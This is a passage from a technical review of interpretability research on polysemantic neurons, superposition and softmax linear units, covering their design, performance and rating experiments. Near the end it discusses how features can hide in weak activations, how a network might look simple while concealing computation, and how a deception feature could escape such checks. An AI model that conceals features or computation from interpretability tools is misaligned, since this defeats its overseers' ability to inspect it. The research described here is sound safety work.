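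In November 2022 Black and colleagues suggested that both neurons and directions might be the wrong unit of analysis. A flat surface divides the inputs that turn a ReLU neuron on from those that leave it off. Two neurons divide the input space into as many as four regions, and adding neurons increases the number of regions exponentially. Within each region, called a polytope, the same neurons are active throughout, so the network is a linear function. Neighbouring polytopes differ in whether a single neuron is active, so their linear functions are usually similar. Black and colleagues proposed treating a group of neighbouring polytopes as a feature.

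One explanation was that the meaning of a direction can depend on how large the activations along it are. Scaling up the hidden activations that InceptionV1 produced for a photograph of a cougar changed the network's answer to cheetah, although their direction stayed the same. On this view, a neuron seems polysemantic because its direction passes through several regions of activation space, each with one meaning.

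Black and colleagues tested three predictions. One was that, if regions are the real units, activations that lie close together should share a meaning. They grouped activations from MLP layers of GPT-2 Small and found that most groups were monosemantic, such as one for DNA sequences. Grouping the activations only by which neurons were on or off also worked, and put "http" together with "https". This is weak evidence that regions are the real units because, as Black and colleagues recognise, any network that treats similar inputs similarly will have small regions with a consistent meaning.

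They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They found a small but statistically clear difference in InceptionV1, which an untrained network did not show. Finally, they expected the network's answer to change where boundaries were dense. This was only partly true, because scaling activations up often changed the answer in places with few boundaries.

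One result from Black and colleagues favoured directions over polytopes. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method of breaking data into additive parts, to find 64 directions in the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small that seemed largely monosemantic, even though the individual neurons did not. They were unsure whether polytopes were worth the extra complexity. Their account is compatible with superposition, since they expect a network to place polytope boundaries where it needs to suppress interference between overlapping features.

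Haider and colleagues measured activation ranges, some of which support the idea that a unit's meaning depends on how active it is. In GPT-2, the ranges for different text categories overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

A clearer case comes from the gated MLP layers of newer models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = Swish(g) × u

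Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that is slightly negative for negative inputs. Because g and u come from separate sets of input weights, each can be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of signs. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". When g and u were both negative, the neuron's largest activations came where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". When only u was negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The other two combinations showed no obvious pattern. The activations connected with "again" were small, so a list of the neuron's strongest examples would have missed them. The neuron's design allows it to respond in several ways, whether or not the layer is short of neurons.

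### Features that people do not recognise

A neuron might also have a single meaning that researchers don't recognize. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. If it learned to detect an important, previously unknown chemical structure, a neuron for that structure might seem to respond to a random mixture of things until people understood the feature.

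In language models, the common property may simply be a word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that studies of polysemantic neurons have overlooked whether the inputs that activate a neuron for several concepts contain the same word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers would appear to combine finance with geography, but it may only detect the word. The "press" neuron that Geva and colleagues found raised the same difficulty.

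This explanation is hard to rule out, because any collection of inputs fits some rule, even if the rule is only a list of those inputs. It becomes testable if we define a feature, as Olah suggested, as whatever would get its own neuron in a large enough network. Larger models should then give an unfamiliar but genuine feature its own neuron, and should divide an arbitrary mixture among several neurons. The test is imperfect, because larger models may also split broad features.

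### Evidence from language models

In 2022 there was very little evidence from real language models to separate these explanations. Elhage and colleagues thought the best support for their toy models was that they matched existing observations. They noted that polysemantic neurons exist, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones. In InceptionV1, polysemantic neurons are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. The group also reported, from experience and without a count, that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformers are often extremely polysemantic. They suggested that this layer may have to tell apart many rare uses of the same token, such as "die" in English, German and Dutch.

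Accidental overlaps would also leave a layer with both kinds of neuron. The pattern in InceptionV1 fits superposition better, but it comes from a vision model and depends on an assumption about which features are rare. The 64 directions in GPT-2 Small show that directions can be easier to read than neurons. But they are far fewer than the layer's 3,072 neurons, so the features could have been misaligned with the neurons without superposition. The most direct hint of superposition in language models that year came from models with softmax linear units, which seemed to rely on LayerNorm to preserve features spread thinly over many neurons.

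The three "social security" neurons reported in May 2023 were better evidence for superposition, which predicts that some features will be readable only from several neurons together. The accidental mechanism, in its simplest form, would have put the phrase on a single neuron that also responded to something else. The three neurons still did not show that the layer had too few neurons for its features.

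Accidental overlaps may still account for some polysemantic neurons, particularly in layers with spare neurons, such as the early layers of the largest OPT model, where most neurons never fired. Training the same model several times from different random weights would help estimate how many. Accidental pairings should change between runs, whereas superposition should keep combining features that rarely occur together. A single unrecognised feature should produce the same apparent mixture in every run.

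## How were softmax linear units meant to give neurons one meaning each?

If training makes features share neurons, researchers can either separate the features afterwards or change the network so that training mixes them less. *Softmax Linear Units*, published by Elhage and colleagues in June 2022, three months before their toy models paper, took the second approach. They expected preventing superposition to be easier than undoing it, if prevention was possible at all.

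Elhage and colleagues started from the idea that people who try to reverse-engineer a language model can also choose its architecture. Two architectures might predict text equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to reverse-engineer. They compare this to hardware design, where a program may be easier to reverse-engineer if the processor it runs on has special instructions for the task. Earlier work on interpretable models, such as rule-based systems for healthcare, had aimed for models that a person could read directly. Elhage and colleagues still expected to do a great deal of reverse engineering and only wanted to make it more feasible.

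An ordinary MLP layer already creates some incentive to align features with neurons, because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's co-authors, explains why in a list of open research problems (Nanda (2023), *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*). If one neuron responds to both feature A and feature B, its activation when A is present also depends on whether B is present, so B interferes with anything the model computes from A. Giving each feature its own neuron avoids this interference. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the benefit of representing extra features usually outweighs this incentive, so they looked for ways to strengthen the incentive.

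### Competition, sparsity and superlinearity

In an ordinary layer, a neuron's activation doesn't depend on the activations of the other neurons in that layer. Elhage and colleagues wanted to add what neuroscientists call lateral inhibition, in which strongly active neurons suppress the others. Barez and colleagues explain that this competition encourages some neurons to specialise and dominate. A neuron that represents a feature alone can suppress the others, whereas neurons that share a feature suppress one another.

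Sparsity means that only a few neurons are active on any one token, so a feature can't easily be spread over hundreds of them. Earlier work also gave reasons to connect sparsity with interpretability. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which dates back to chemistry in the 1970s, often gives sparse results with a clear physical meaning. In neuroscience, models that describe an image as a sum of a few elements from a large set produced elements that were easy to interpret, such as detectors for edges at a particular angle. But a sparsely active neuron can still respond to one feature on one token and an unrelated feature on another.

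A superlinear function, such as squaring, grows faster than its input. With squaring, an input of 2 to a single neuron gives 4, but the same input split equally between two neurons gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2. With a ReLU, the total is 2 in both cases. *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) describes superlinear functions as amplifying relatively high activations and suppressing relatively low ones. This may encourage a model to represent each feature on one neuron.

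Superlinearity also makes it harder for one neuron to represent two features. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) point out that such a neuron responds too strongly when both features are present, because f(a + b) is greater than f(a) + f(b). If each feature contributes 1 to the input of a squaring neuron, the neuron outputs 4 rather than 2 when both are present.

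The overreaction does harm only when the features occur together, which rare features almost never do. It therefore does little to keep rare features out of superposition, although they are the most likely to be in it.

### From GeLU to SoLU

The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is a modified version of GeLU, a common activation function. If u is a neuron's input, meaning its entry in the vector W_in x + b_in, then

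GeLU(u) ≈ u × sigmoid(1.7u)

sigmoid(z) = exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1)

The sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, so it determines what fraction of u gets through. An input of 4 passes almost unchanged, an input of 1 becomes 0.85, and a large negative input becomes almost zero.

A sigmoid is a softmax with two options. A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each number and dividing by the total. Applied to the pair z and 0, it gives z a weight of exp(z) / (exp(z) + exp(0)), which is the sigmoid of z. A GeLU neuron's gate therefore compares its own input with a fixed value of zero. Elhage and colleagues replaced this with a softmax over all the neurons in the layer and dropped the factor of 1.7:

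SoLU(u)ᵢ = uᵢ × exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Each neuron's gate now depends on the inputs to all the others. Because the gates sum to one, they cannot all be close to one at the same time. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which analysed the neurons of a six-layer SoLU model, describes this as penalising many neurons in a layer for firing at once, although the restriction is built into the activation function rather than added to the training loss as a penalty.

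Elhage and colleagues illustrate SoLU with a layer of four neurons. They round the results to whole numbers where they can, but the more exact values are:

| Input | Softmax weights | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.948, 0.017, 0.017, 0.017) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

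In the first row, the two large inputs suppress the small ones, reducing each from 1 to 0.02. In the other two rows, an input concentrated on one neuron keeps 95% of its size, while an input spread over four keeps only 25%.

Part of that difference is because (4, 0, 0, 0) is longer than (1, 1, 1, 1). A fairer comparison is with (2, 0, 0, 0), which has the same length as (1, 1, 1, 1). SoLU turns it into (1.42, 0, 0, 0), so it keeps 71%. SoLU shrinks the spread feature more because each of its neurons receives a smaller input, which the exponential turns into a much smaller weight, and because those neurons split the softmax weight among themselves.

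The effect is far larger in a layer of realistic width, such as 4,096 neurons. If a feature's input vector has length 10 and the feature gives one neuron an input of 10 and the rest zero, that neuron's activation is about 8.4. If the feature instead gives 100 neurons an input of 1 each, their activations are about 0.0006 each, and the output vector has a length of about 0.006, less than a thousandth of the length in the first case.

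Even a feature with its own neuron needs a strong input in such a wide layer. An input of 4 passed almost unchanged in the four-neuron example, but here it would shrink to about 0.05 if the other 4,095 neurons received zero. The input would have to be above 8.3 to keep half its size, or somewhat less if many of the other inputs were negative.

### The cost of SoLU and its repair

In the first experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but it also made the models worse at predicting text. Elhage and colleagues express this drop in performance as a change in effective size, the size of an ordinary model with the same prediction error. A model with SoLU and no other changes performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models.

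The superposition hypothesis predicts a loss of this kind, because a layer that can no longer spread features over many neurons has to leave some features out. But SoLU also creates large differences in the scale of its output, which could make a network hard to train whatever its features were. In the example with 4,096 neurons, the length of the output changed by a factor of more than a thousand depending on how the input was arranged.

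Elhage and colleagues had problems of scale and optimisation in mind when they tried adding a LayerNorm between the activation function and the output matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out LN(SoLU(u)) + b_out

The extra LayerNorm removed the performance penalty, and the neurons still seemed easier to interpret. When researchers study a neuron in one of these models, they look at its activation before this LayerNorm.

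LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

LN(a) = γ × (a − mean(a)) / sd(a) + β

where γ and β are learned numbers for each neuron. Multiplying every entry of a by the same positive number c also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by c. The factor c then cancels, so LN(ca) = LN(a).

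The denominator of the softmax, Z = Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), is the same for every neuron on a given token. Dividing by Z therefore rescales the whole vector, and LayerNorm cancels it:

LN(SoLU(u)) = LN(u × exp(u) / Z) = LN(u × exp(u))

The softmax denominator does not affect the output of the repaired layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could, in principle, train a model with u × exp(u) as its activation function and switch to SoLU afterwards. The model would produce the same text, and only the activations that researchers read would change.

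The exponential and LayerNorm still shape the model during training. Because each input is multiplied by its exponential, the output grows much faster than the input, so an input of 1 gives 2.7 and an input of 2 gives 14.8. Neurons also still compete somewhat, because one very large value increases the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides all the others.

### A loophole in the repaired design

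LayerNorm can also restore features that SoLU has shrunk. The examples below again use four neurons, with γ = 1 and β = 0. One feature gives the first neuron an input of 4, and another gives the second and third neurons an input of 1 each.

| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated feature | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
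| Spread feature | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Both | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

After SoLU, the vector for the concentrated feature is about seven times as long as the vector for the spread feature. After LayerNorm, both have a length of 2, so the spread feature can affect the rest of the model as much as the concentrated one.

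When both features are present, the spread one almost disappears. The second and third neurons then differ from the inactive fourth neuron by only 0.03 after LayerNorm, compared with 2 when the spread feature is present alone. A spread feature can therefore pass through the layer mainly on tokens where no neuron is strongly active.

This would allow a trained model to keep some features on single neurons and spread others thinly over many. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that at least part of the performance was recovered because features were "smuggled through" in this way. A researcher who looked only at the SoLU activations would see little sign of the spread-out features, because their activations would all be close to zero.

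The extra LayerNorm also makes an activation's size harder to interpret. How much of its output vector a neuron adds to the residual stream now depends on both its own activation and the standard deviation of the whole layer's activations, which changes from token to token. So an activation of 0.01 could have a large effect on one token and almost none on another.

The algebra shows only that the loophole exists. Elhage and colleagues also found signs that their trained models used it, but Bagiński and colleagues found no compelling evidence of this in a quick hackathon test of a one-layer model.

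### Performance of the repaired models

A company that spends millions of dollars training a model is unlikely to accept a much worse one in return for readable neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested whether a transformer using SoLU with the extra LayerNorm could perform as well as a standard one with an architecture similar to GPT-3's. They trained both versions at sizes from one layer and about 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, with each size roughly four times the one before.

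At every size, the SoLU model performed like a baseline model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. This usually meant a difference of at most 0.01 nats in loss, a measure of prediction error, out of a total of 1.6 to 3 nats. The largest SoLU model matched a baseline 1.01 times its size. Larger models may have benefited slightly more from SoLU, but the researchers thought all these differences were probably noise.

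They also compared the models on six kinds of task, since similar average loss can hide a weakness in a particular skill:

- predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA)
- school science questions (ARC and OpenBookQA)
- general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA)
- arithmetic
- exam questions from many subjects (MMLU)
- choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag)

SoLU models seemed to do better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA. Results on most other tasks were similar, and neither version had a consistent advantage. The comparison may slightly understate SoLU's performance, because the training settings came from earlier work on the baseline and weren't tuned for SoLU. Computing the softmax slowed training by less than 1%.

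In the larger models, Elhage and colleagues divided each MLP layer among several processors. To avoid extra communication, they applied the softmax and the LayerNorm separately to each processor's share of the neurons, rather than to the whole layer as in the formula. Neurons in these models therefore competed only with others in the same group. In informal checks, this had no substantial effect on performance or on how interpretable the neurons seemed.

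These results apply only to the version with the extra LayerNorm, which allows superposition, so they do not show that a model can do without superposition without performing worse. For SoLU alone, the only estimate is the 30 to 50% loss from the preliminary experiments, and some of that loss may have come from problems of scale.

Models with equal scores can also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared SoLU and GeLU models by stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a trained linear layer. As a control, the researchers joined a model to an identical copy of itself to show how much of any loss in performance came from the difficulty of training the connection. They concluded that SoLU and GeLU layers differ in how much they can express, though ordinary tasks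 do not easily reveal this. They conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers.

The extra LayerNorm did not preserve accuracy in every architecture. Hollard and colleagues added SoLU followed by LayerNorm to small image-recognition networks and tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in two versions of MobileNet but by only about 1% in ConvNeXt, a newer design. They infer that the MobileNets depend on interference between features. However, they applied SoLU to the output of each block, just before the network adds it to the residual stream, whereas the language models applied it to the hidden neurons. Adding SoLU also reduced MobileNet's accuracy by less, 17%, when they replaced its usual batch normalisation with LayerNorm.

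## Did softmax linear units make neurons readable?

Elhage and colleagues tested their models with SoLU and the extra LayerNorm by asking people to interpret their neurons. In models of up to 40 layers, raters found that about 60% of SoLU neurons each followed a single rule, compared with about 35% of neurons in ordinary models. The gain was much smaller in the largest model, and the team later lost confidence in the test.

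### The rating experiment

Researchers had needed two papers to verify a handful of curve detectors in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues could not study hundreds of language-model neurons that closely, so they checked only whether a brief look at each neuron suggested a plausible interpretation.

For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron fired strongly. Red shading showed how active the neuron was on each token. The rater spent one to two minutes looking for a common theme, and marked the neuron "interpretable" if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase relating to music. Geva and colleagues had used a much looser standard, since their students recorded any pattern that three of 25 prefixes shared.

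The experiment covered models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, the team drew 60 neurons at random from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, for a total of 600. Another 60 came from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Raters saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one came from.

Sixty neurons per model is a small sample. If the true shares are 35% and 60%, the standard error of the gap between two models is

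√(0.35 × 0.65 / 60 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 60) ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, 17 points either way.

| Comparison | Neurons of each kind | Ordinary | SoLU | Gap in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical size up to 40 layers | 60 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 (8 to 42) |
| The four sizes up to 40 layers together | 240 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 (16 to 34) |
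| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 8 (−9 to 26) |

The combined result for the four smaller model sizes is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the percentages correspond to 20 and 25 neurons, and a difference of five neurons is compatible with either no gain or the same gain as in the smaller models. These ranges account only for random variation in which neurons the team sampled, not for differences between raters or training runs.

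The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models. Elhage and colleagues infer that LayerNorm may provide part of the benefit. This is plausible because LayerNorm makes neurons compete a little, but 60 neurons are too few to distinguish the halfway score from either of the other two.

### Three raters, all of them authors

Three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, rated the neurons. Two of them marked about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. The third marked about 20% and 60%. After unblinding the data, the team discussed this difference and concluded that the third rater had used a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore weak activations.

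A stricter standard alone should have lowered both of that rater's figures, but the SoLU figure stayed the same. The activation function may explain this, because it makes weak activations harder to see. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 6 on one token and 3 on another. With GeLU, its activations are about 6 and 3, so the second token is shaded half as strongly as the first. With SoLU, in a layer of 4,096 neurons whose other inputs are all zero, the activations are about 0.54 and 0.015, so the second token looks almost blank. A rater who counted weak activations against a neuron would therefore judge a neuron in the ordinary model more harshly than a SoLU neuron with the same inputs. The two more lenient raters also saw a gap, so this is probably not the full explanation.

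The difference in shading could also have weakened the blinding. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, a member of the team described the two kinds of model as "night and day different to look at" in a video accompanying the paper. If so, raters who had worked with SoLU models might have recognised them without a label, and Elhage had trained these models himself. The summary's author wanted the experiment repeated with a larger sample.

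The raters also saw almost no counterexamples. If a neuron fired on some phrases about music but not others, a rater would notice only if one of the 20 snippets contained a phrase it didn't fire on. This limitation affects ordinary and SoLU neurons alike, so it casts more doubt on the figures of 35% and 60% than on the gap between them.

### The drop at 64 layers

Elhage and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller gain in the largest model. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are still interpretable but take a person more than two minutes to identify. The team did have the impression that the concepts were more sophisticated. Alternatively, something about very deep models or their training may weaken SoLU's effect.

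If the first explanation were right and concepts simply became harder to recognise, the ordinary model's score should have fallen too, but it was about the same at 64 layers as at the smaller sizes. The explanation could still be right if the neurons that raters can read in ordinary models are mostly the simple ones, at any size. Giving raters more time with the same 120 neurons would have tested the explanation directly.

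The drop is also uncertain. The gap between SoLU and ordinary models shrank by 17 points, but the margin of error was 19, so the true gap may not have shrunk. The share of readable SoLU neurons fell by 18 points, with a margin of 14, so the SoLU neurons probably did change somewhat.

### Can a short description predict a SoLU neuron?

*Neuron to Graph* (May 2023) reports a more demanding test on a SoLU model with six layers of 3,072 neurons. For every neuron, a program took ten of the 20 snippets that activated the neuron most strongly and worked out which tokens made it fire and which earlier tokens were needed as context. The program then used these patterns to predict where the neuron would fire in the other ten snippets, counting any activation of at least half the neuron's maximum as firing.

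The average F1 score was 0.68 in the first layer and fell steadily to 0.37 in the last. Listing the tokens that had activated the neuron, without any context, scored 0.53 and 0.27 in those layers. The program matched exact tokens, so it would do badly on a neuron for a broad topic that many different words can express. The low scores in later layers therefore don't necessarily mean those neurons were polysemantic.

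Some SoLU neurons were polysemantic even in their strongest examples. One responded to variations on a Dutch phrase containing "de betrokken", to the English phrase "a fun, over the top", and to the Swedish "kollegers berättigade". The study did not include an ordinary model, so it can't show whether such neurons are rarer with SoLU.

### Neurons the team could read

Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models informally. They chose example neurons that interested them and did not systematically compare the models with ordinary ones, but they report that they had been unable to find most of these neurons before using SoLU.

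Their best-supported example is a neuron in a one-layer model that fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits that often appears in web addresses. In such a model, a neuron can affect the output only through its own output vector, so the team could check their interpretation by converting that vector into token scores. The neuron raised the scores of fragments in mixed upper and lower case and lowered those of common English words. It therefore amounts to a complete rule that predicts more base64 when the text is already base64. Other neurons responded to text in capital letters and to numbers followed by a comma, as in "12,000".

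In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) later used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the 512 neurons of an ordinary one-layer model. They found features for base64, hexadecimal numbers and capital letters, each of which had its own neuron in SoLU models. In the ordinary model, base64 had no neuron of its own. The neuron that best matched the base64 feature had a correlation with it of only 0.18, and it also responded to computer code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The two models differed in other ways, including their training data, but the comparison suggests that SoLU had moved a real feature onto a single neuron.

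Neurons in the middle layers of the larger SoLU models represented more abstract concepts. One fired on numbers only when they were counts of people, whether written as digits or words. Another seemed to help the model follow the columns of a table typed in plain text.

Some neurons appeared to split as models grew. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had neurons for particular characters within them, such as "3". Similarly, a neuron for English-looking tokens in German text was replaced by neurons for individual words such as "die". Gurnee and colleagues later proposed splitting as one reason larger models may need several neurons to detect a broad feature. Features extracted from a model can also split. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature when they extracted 512 features and three when they extracted 4,096.

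### From tokens to words and back

SoLU made the biggest difference in the early layers, where Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress interpreting neurons in ordinary models. Many early neurons seemed to combine tokens into meaningful units, which they called de-tokenization. For example, one neuron fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending", which the model receives as "Trend" and "ing". Others identified a token's meaning from its context. Three neurons fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none fired on the English verb. Separate neurons fired on the character "<" in Python code, web pages and online chat logs.

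Late neurons often helped convert words back into tokens, which the team called re-tokenization. To write "stragglers", for example, a model has to produce "st", "rag" and "glers" in turn. One neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely. Another fired on "n" and made "app" more likely, which helps to spell "nappies". In effect, such neurons add words to the model's output vocabulary that are available only after certain tokens.

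These interpretations relied mostly on strong activations. Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons in the early layers of ordinary models over a wider range of text and found that a neuron that detected one phrase usually responded to many others. The "Trending" neuron may therefore have had other uses that went unnoticed.

Later studies of ordinary models have nevertheless confirmed that early layers assemble words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) showed from GPT-2's weights alone that some first-layer attention heads link word pieces that belong together, such as "tarian" with an earlier "Liber". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that models retrieve a word's representation from the MLP layers before it appears in the residual stream at the word's last token. It describes each word's representation as a combination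 of several vectors, which leaves less of a role for single-word neurons.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and the MLP. They took words that are normally a single token in Llama 2 7B, split them in two, and measured how closely the final result matched the intact word. The model correctly assembled "poor" from "po" and "or", but did badly with "error" from "err" and "or". Copying the output of one early attention layer from "poor" into "error" moved the result 53% of the way to "poor". For pairs that shared their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way to the other word, while copying the MLP output in the same layer moved it 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. The same division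 of roles appeared in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6 to 30% of layers.

This supports Elhage and colleagues' general account of early MLP layers. It does not validate the individual neurons, because Busigin and Pinter replaced the output of whole layers.

### Features hidden by LayerNorm

To test whether trained models used the loophole in the repaired design, Elhage and colleagues collected texts at many levels of activation and compared a neuron's activations before and after LayerNorm. Neurons that had seemed readable responded to many more unrelated texts after LayerNorm, especially at weak activations. One author then studied a neuron for the words "left" and "right", which fired most on descriptions of body parts, as in "left arm". He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description and found that, among weak activations, unrelated texts were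 much more common after LayerNorm than before. He did this informally and knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm, so his judgements may have been biased, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an illusion.

We would expect this result if features were passing through the layer in small activations. But on a token where no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm would enlarge meaningless noise as much as a feature. To show that the model uses these activations, researchers would need to change them and measure the effect on its predictions. They would probably need to change many neurons at once, since each would carry only a small part of a spread-out feature.

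In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues accept the team's interpretation. They describe the suppressed neurons as still polysemantic, with many features compressed into them, and suggest that constraining one part of a network may not remove the pressure toward superposition.

### Restored performance as evidence for superposition

SoLU lowered performance, and adding LayerNorm restored it. This fits the idea that superposition helps a model predict text, since suppressing superposition should then hurt performance and allowing it again should restore it. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real evidence for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemantic neurons, but described it as circumstantial.

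The evidence that LayerNorm restored performance by letting spread-out features through is circumstantial, because LayerNorm also evens out the scale of the layer's output, which might have restored performance by itself. The two effects are hard to separate, since SoLU suppresses spread-out features by making the output small when they are present. The left/right neuron adds some support, because it showed unrelated activity where the hypothesis predicted it.

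SoLU models may also have lost some features altogether. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports that joining early SoLU layers to late GeLU layers raised prediction error more than joining early GeLU layers to late SoLU layers. The paper suggests that the GeLU layers may carry more useful information. Its models had only 9 to 13 million parameters, so the result may not apply to the larger ones, where SoLU and ordinary models performed equally well.

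### Losing confidence in the metric

Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to their paper. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. They now consider the rating a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

Top examples give an incomplete picture of any neuron, and SoLU makes the problem worse. In an ordinary model, a neuron's second meaning may produce activations half as strong as its first, and some of these will appear in the examples the rater sees. SoLU can shrink them to a few per cent, which improves the neuron's rating even if the second meaning is still present and LayerNorm later restores its strength. Raters therefore can't tell whether a model has fewer mixed neurons or just mixes features at lower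 activations.

Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SoLU, said that focusing on top-activating examples was a weakness of their earlier work. For their 2023 ratings, they divided each neuron's activations into 11 equal intervals from zero to the maximum and sampled text from each interval.

### Is a partly readable model worse than an unreadable one?

"Softmax Linear Units" raised the concern that a researcher who saw only the SoLU activations might believe they had found every feature. On LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that a model that only appears interpretable is more dangerous than an uninterpretable one. He compared SoLU to CycleGAN, an image-conversion network that learned to hide information about the original picture in its output. He suggested that pressure to look interpretable could similarly produce a network that looks simple but hides its important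 computation.

The comparison is imperfect, because a SoLU model is trained only to predict text, not to look interpretable. Its weak activations are hard to see because of how the activation function works. But Gwern also argued that researchers keep methods that seem to produce interpretable models with little loss of performance, and that some methods may pass this test only because the researchers' tools are too weak to detect what remains uninterpretable. The team later warned of much the same problem with its metric.

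*Interpretability isn't free*, another LessWrong post from the time, argued that equal performance should have aroused suspicion. If a network benefits from representing more concepts than it has neurons, then giving every neuron a single meaning must worsen its performance at a fixed size and architecture. Adding neurons would not solve the problem, because there is no natural limit to how finely a model can usefully divide its concepts. A commenter suggested that clearer divisions within a network might help it train better, which could avoid this loss.

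Elhage and colleagues accepted that the hidden features were a serious concern and suspected they were harder to study than the features of an ordinary model. They still regarded SoLU as an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before, including some in the first MLP layer.

SoLU's readable neurons are more useful for showing that a model has a feature than for showing that it lacks one. A readable neuron for base64 text, once checked against its output weights, is good evidence that the model represents such text. But failing to find a neuron for deceiving the user in SoLU activations is poor evidence that the model has no such feature, because SoLU makes some features almost invisible and this could be one of them.

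## Could any architecture guarantee one concept per neuron?

Nobody has yet shown a language model in which every neuron has a single meaning. Small artificial networks have come close when they had more neurons than features. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues concluded that architecture alone could not do the same for language models. Other groups have since built more readable models, but most measured something other than the meaning of individual neurons.

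### Two solutions with the same loss

The SoLU paper changed the activation function. Five months later, in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) kept the ordinary ReLU and tried to influence which of several possible solutions training would find.

They generated data with 512 features. On average, each feature was active in one example out of 64, with a random value between 0 and 1, so a typical example contained eight active features. A fixed random matrix P compressed the list of feature values f into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover f from them:

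h = ReLU(W₁Pf + b)

y = W₂h

loss = ‖f − y‖²

The researchers could choose the number of neurons in h freely. In most experiments it was 1,024, or two per feature.

They tested each neuron by turning on one feature at a time at full strength. They divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all 512 features, and called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. A neuron with responses of 3 to one feature, 1 to another and 0 to the rest would score 0.75.

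Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999 for monosemanticity.

### Negative biases

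The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative entries in the bias vector b, while the most polysemantic ones had positive entries. Features inevitably interfere with each other when 512 directions share 64 dimensions. A negative bias acts as a threshold that filters out weak interference, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

To estimate this interference, suppose each feature has a random direction of length 1, and a neuron's input weights point along its own feature's direction. Eight other active features then change the neuron's input by about √(8 × 1/3 × 1/64) ≈ 0.2, up or down. A bias of −0.4 would keep the neuron inactive on about 97% of the examples that lack its feature. It would also make the neuron miss weak instances of the feature, so the best bias balances false activations against misses.

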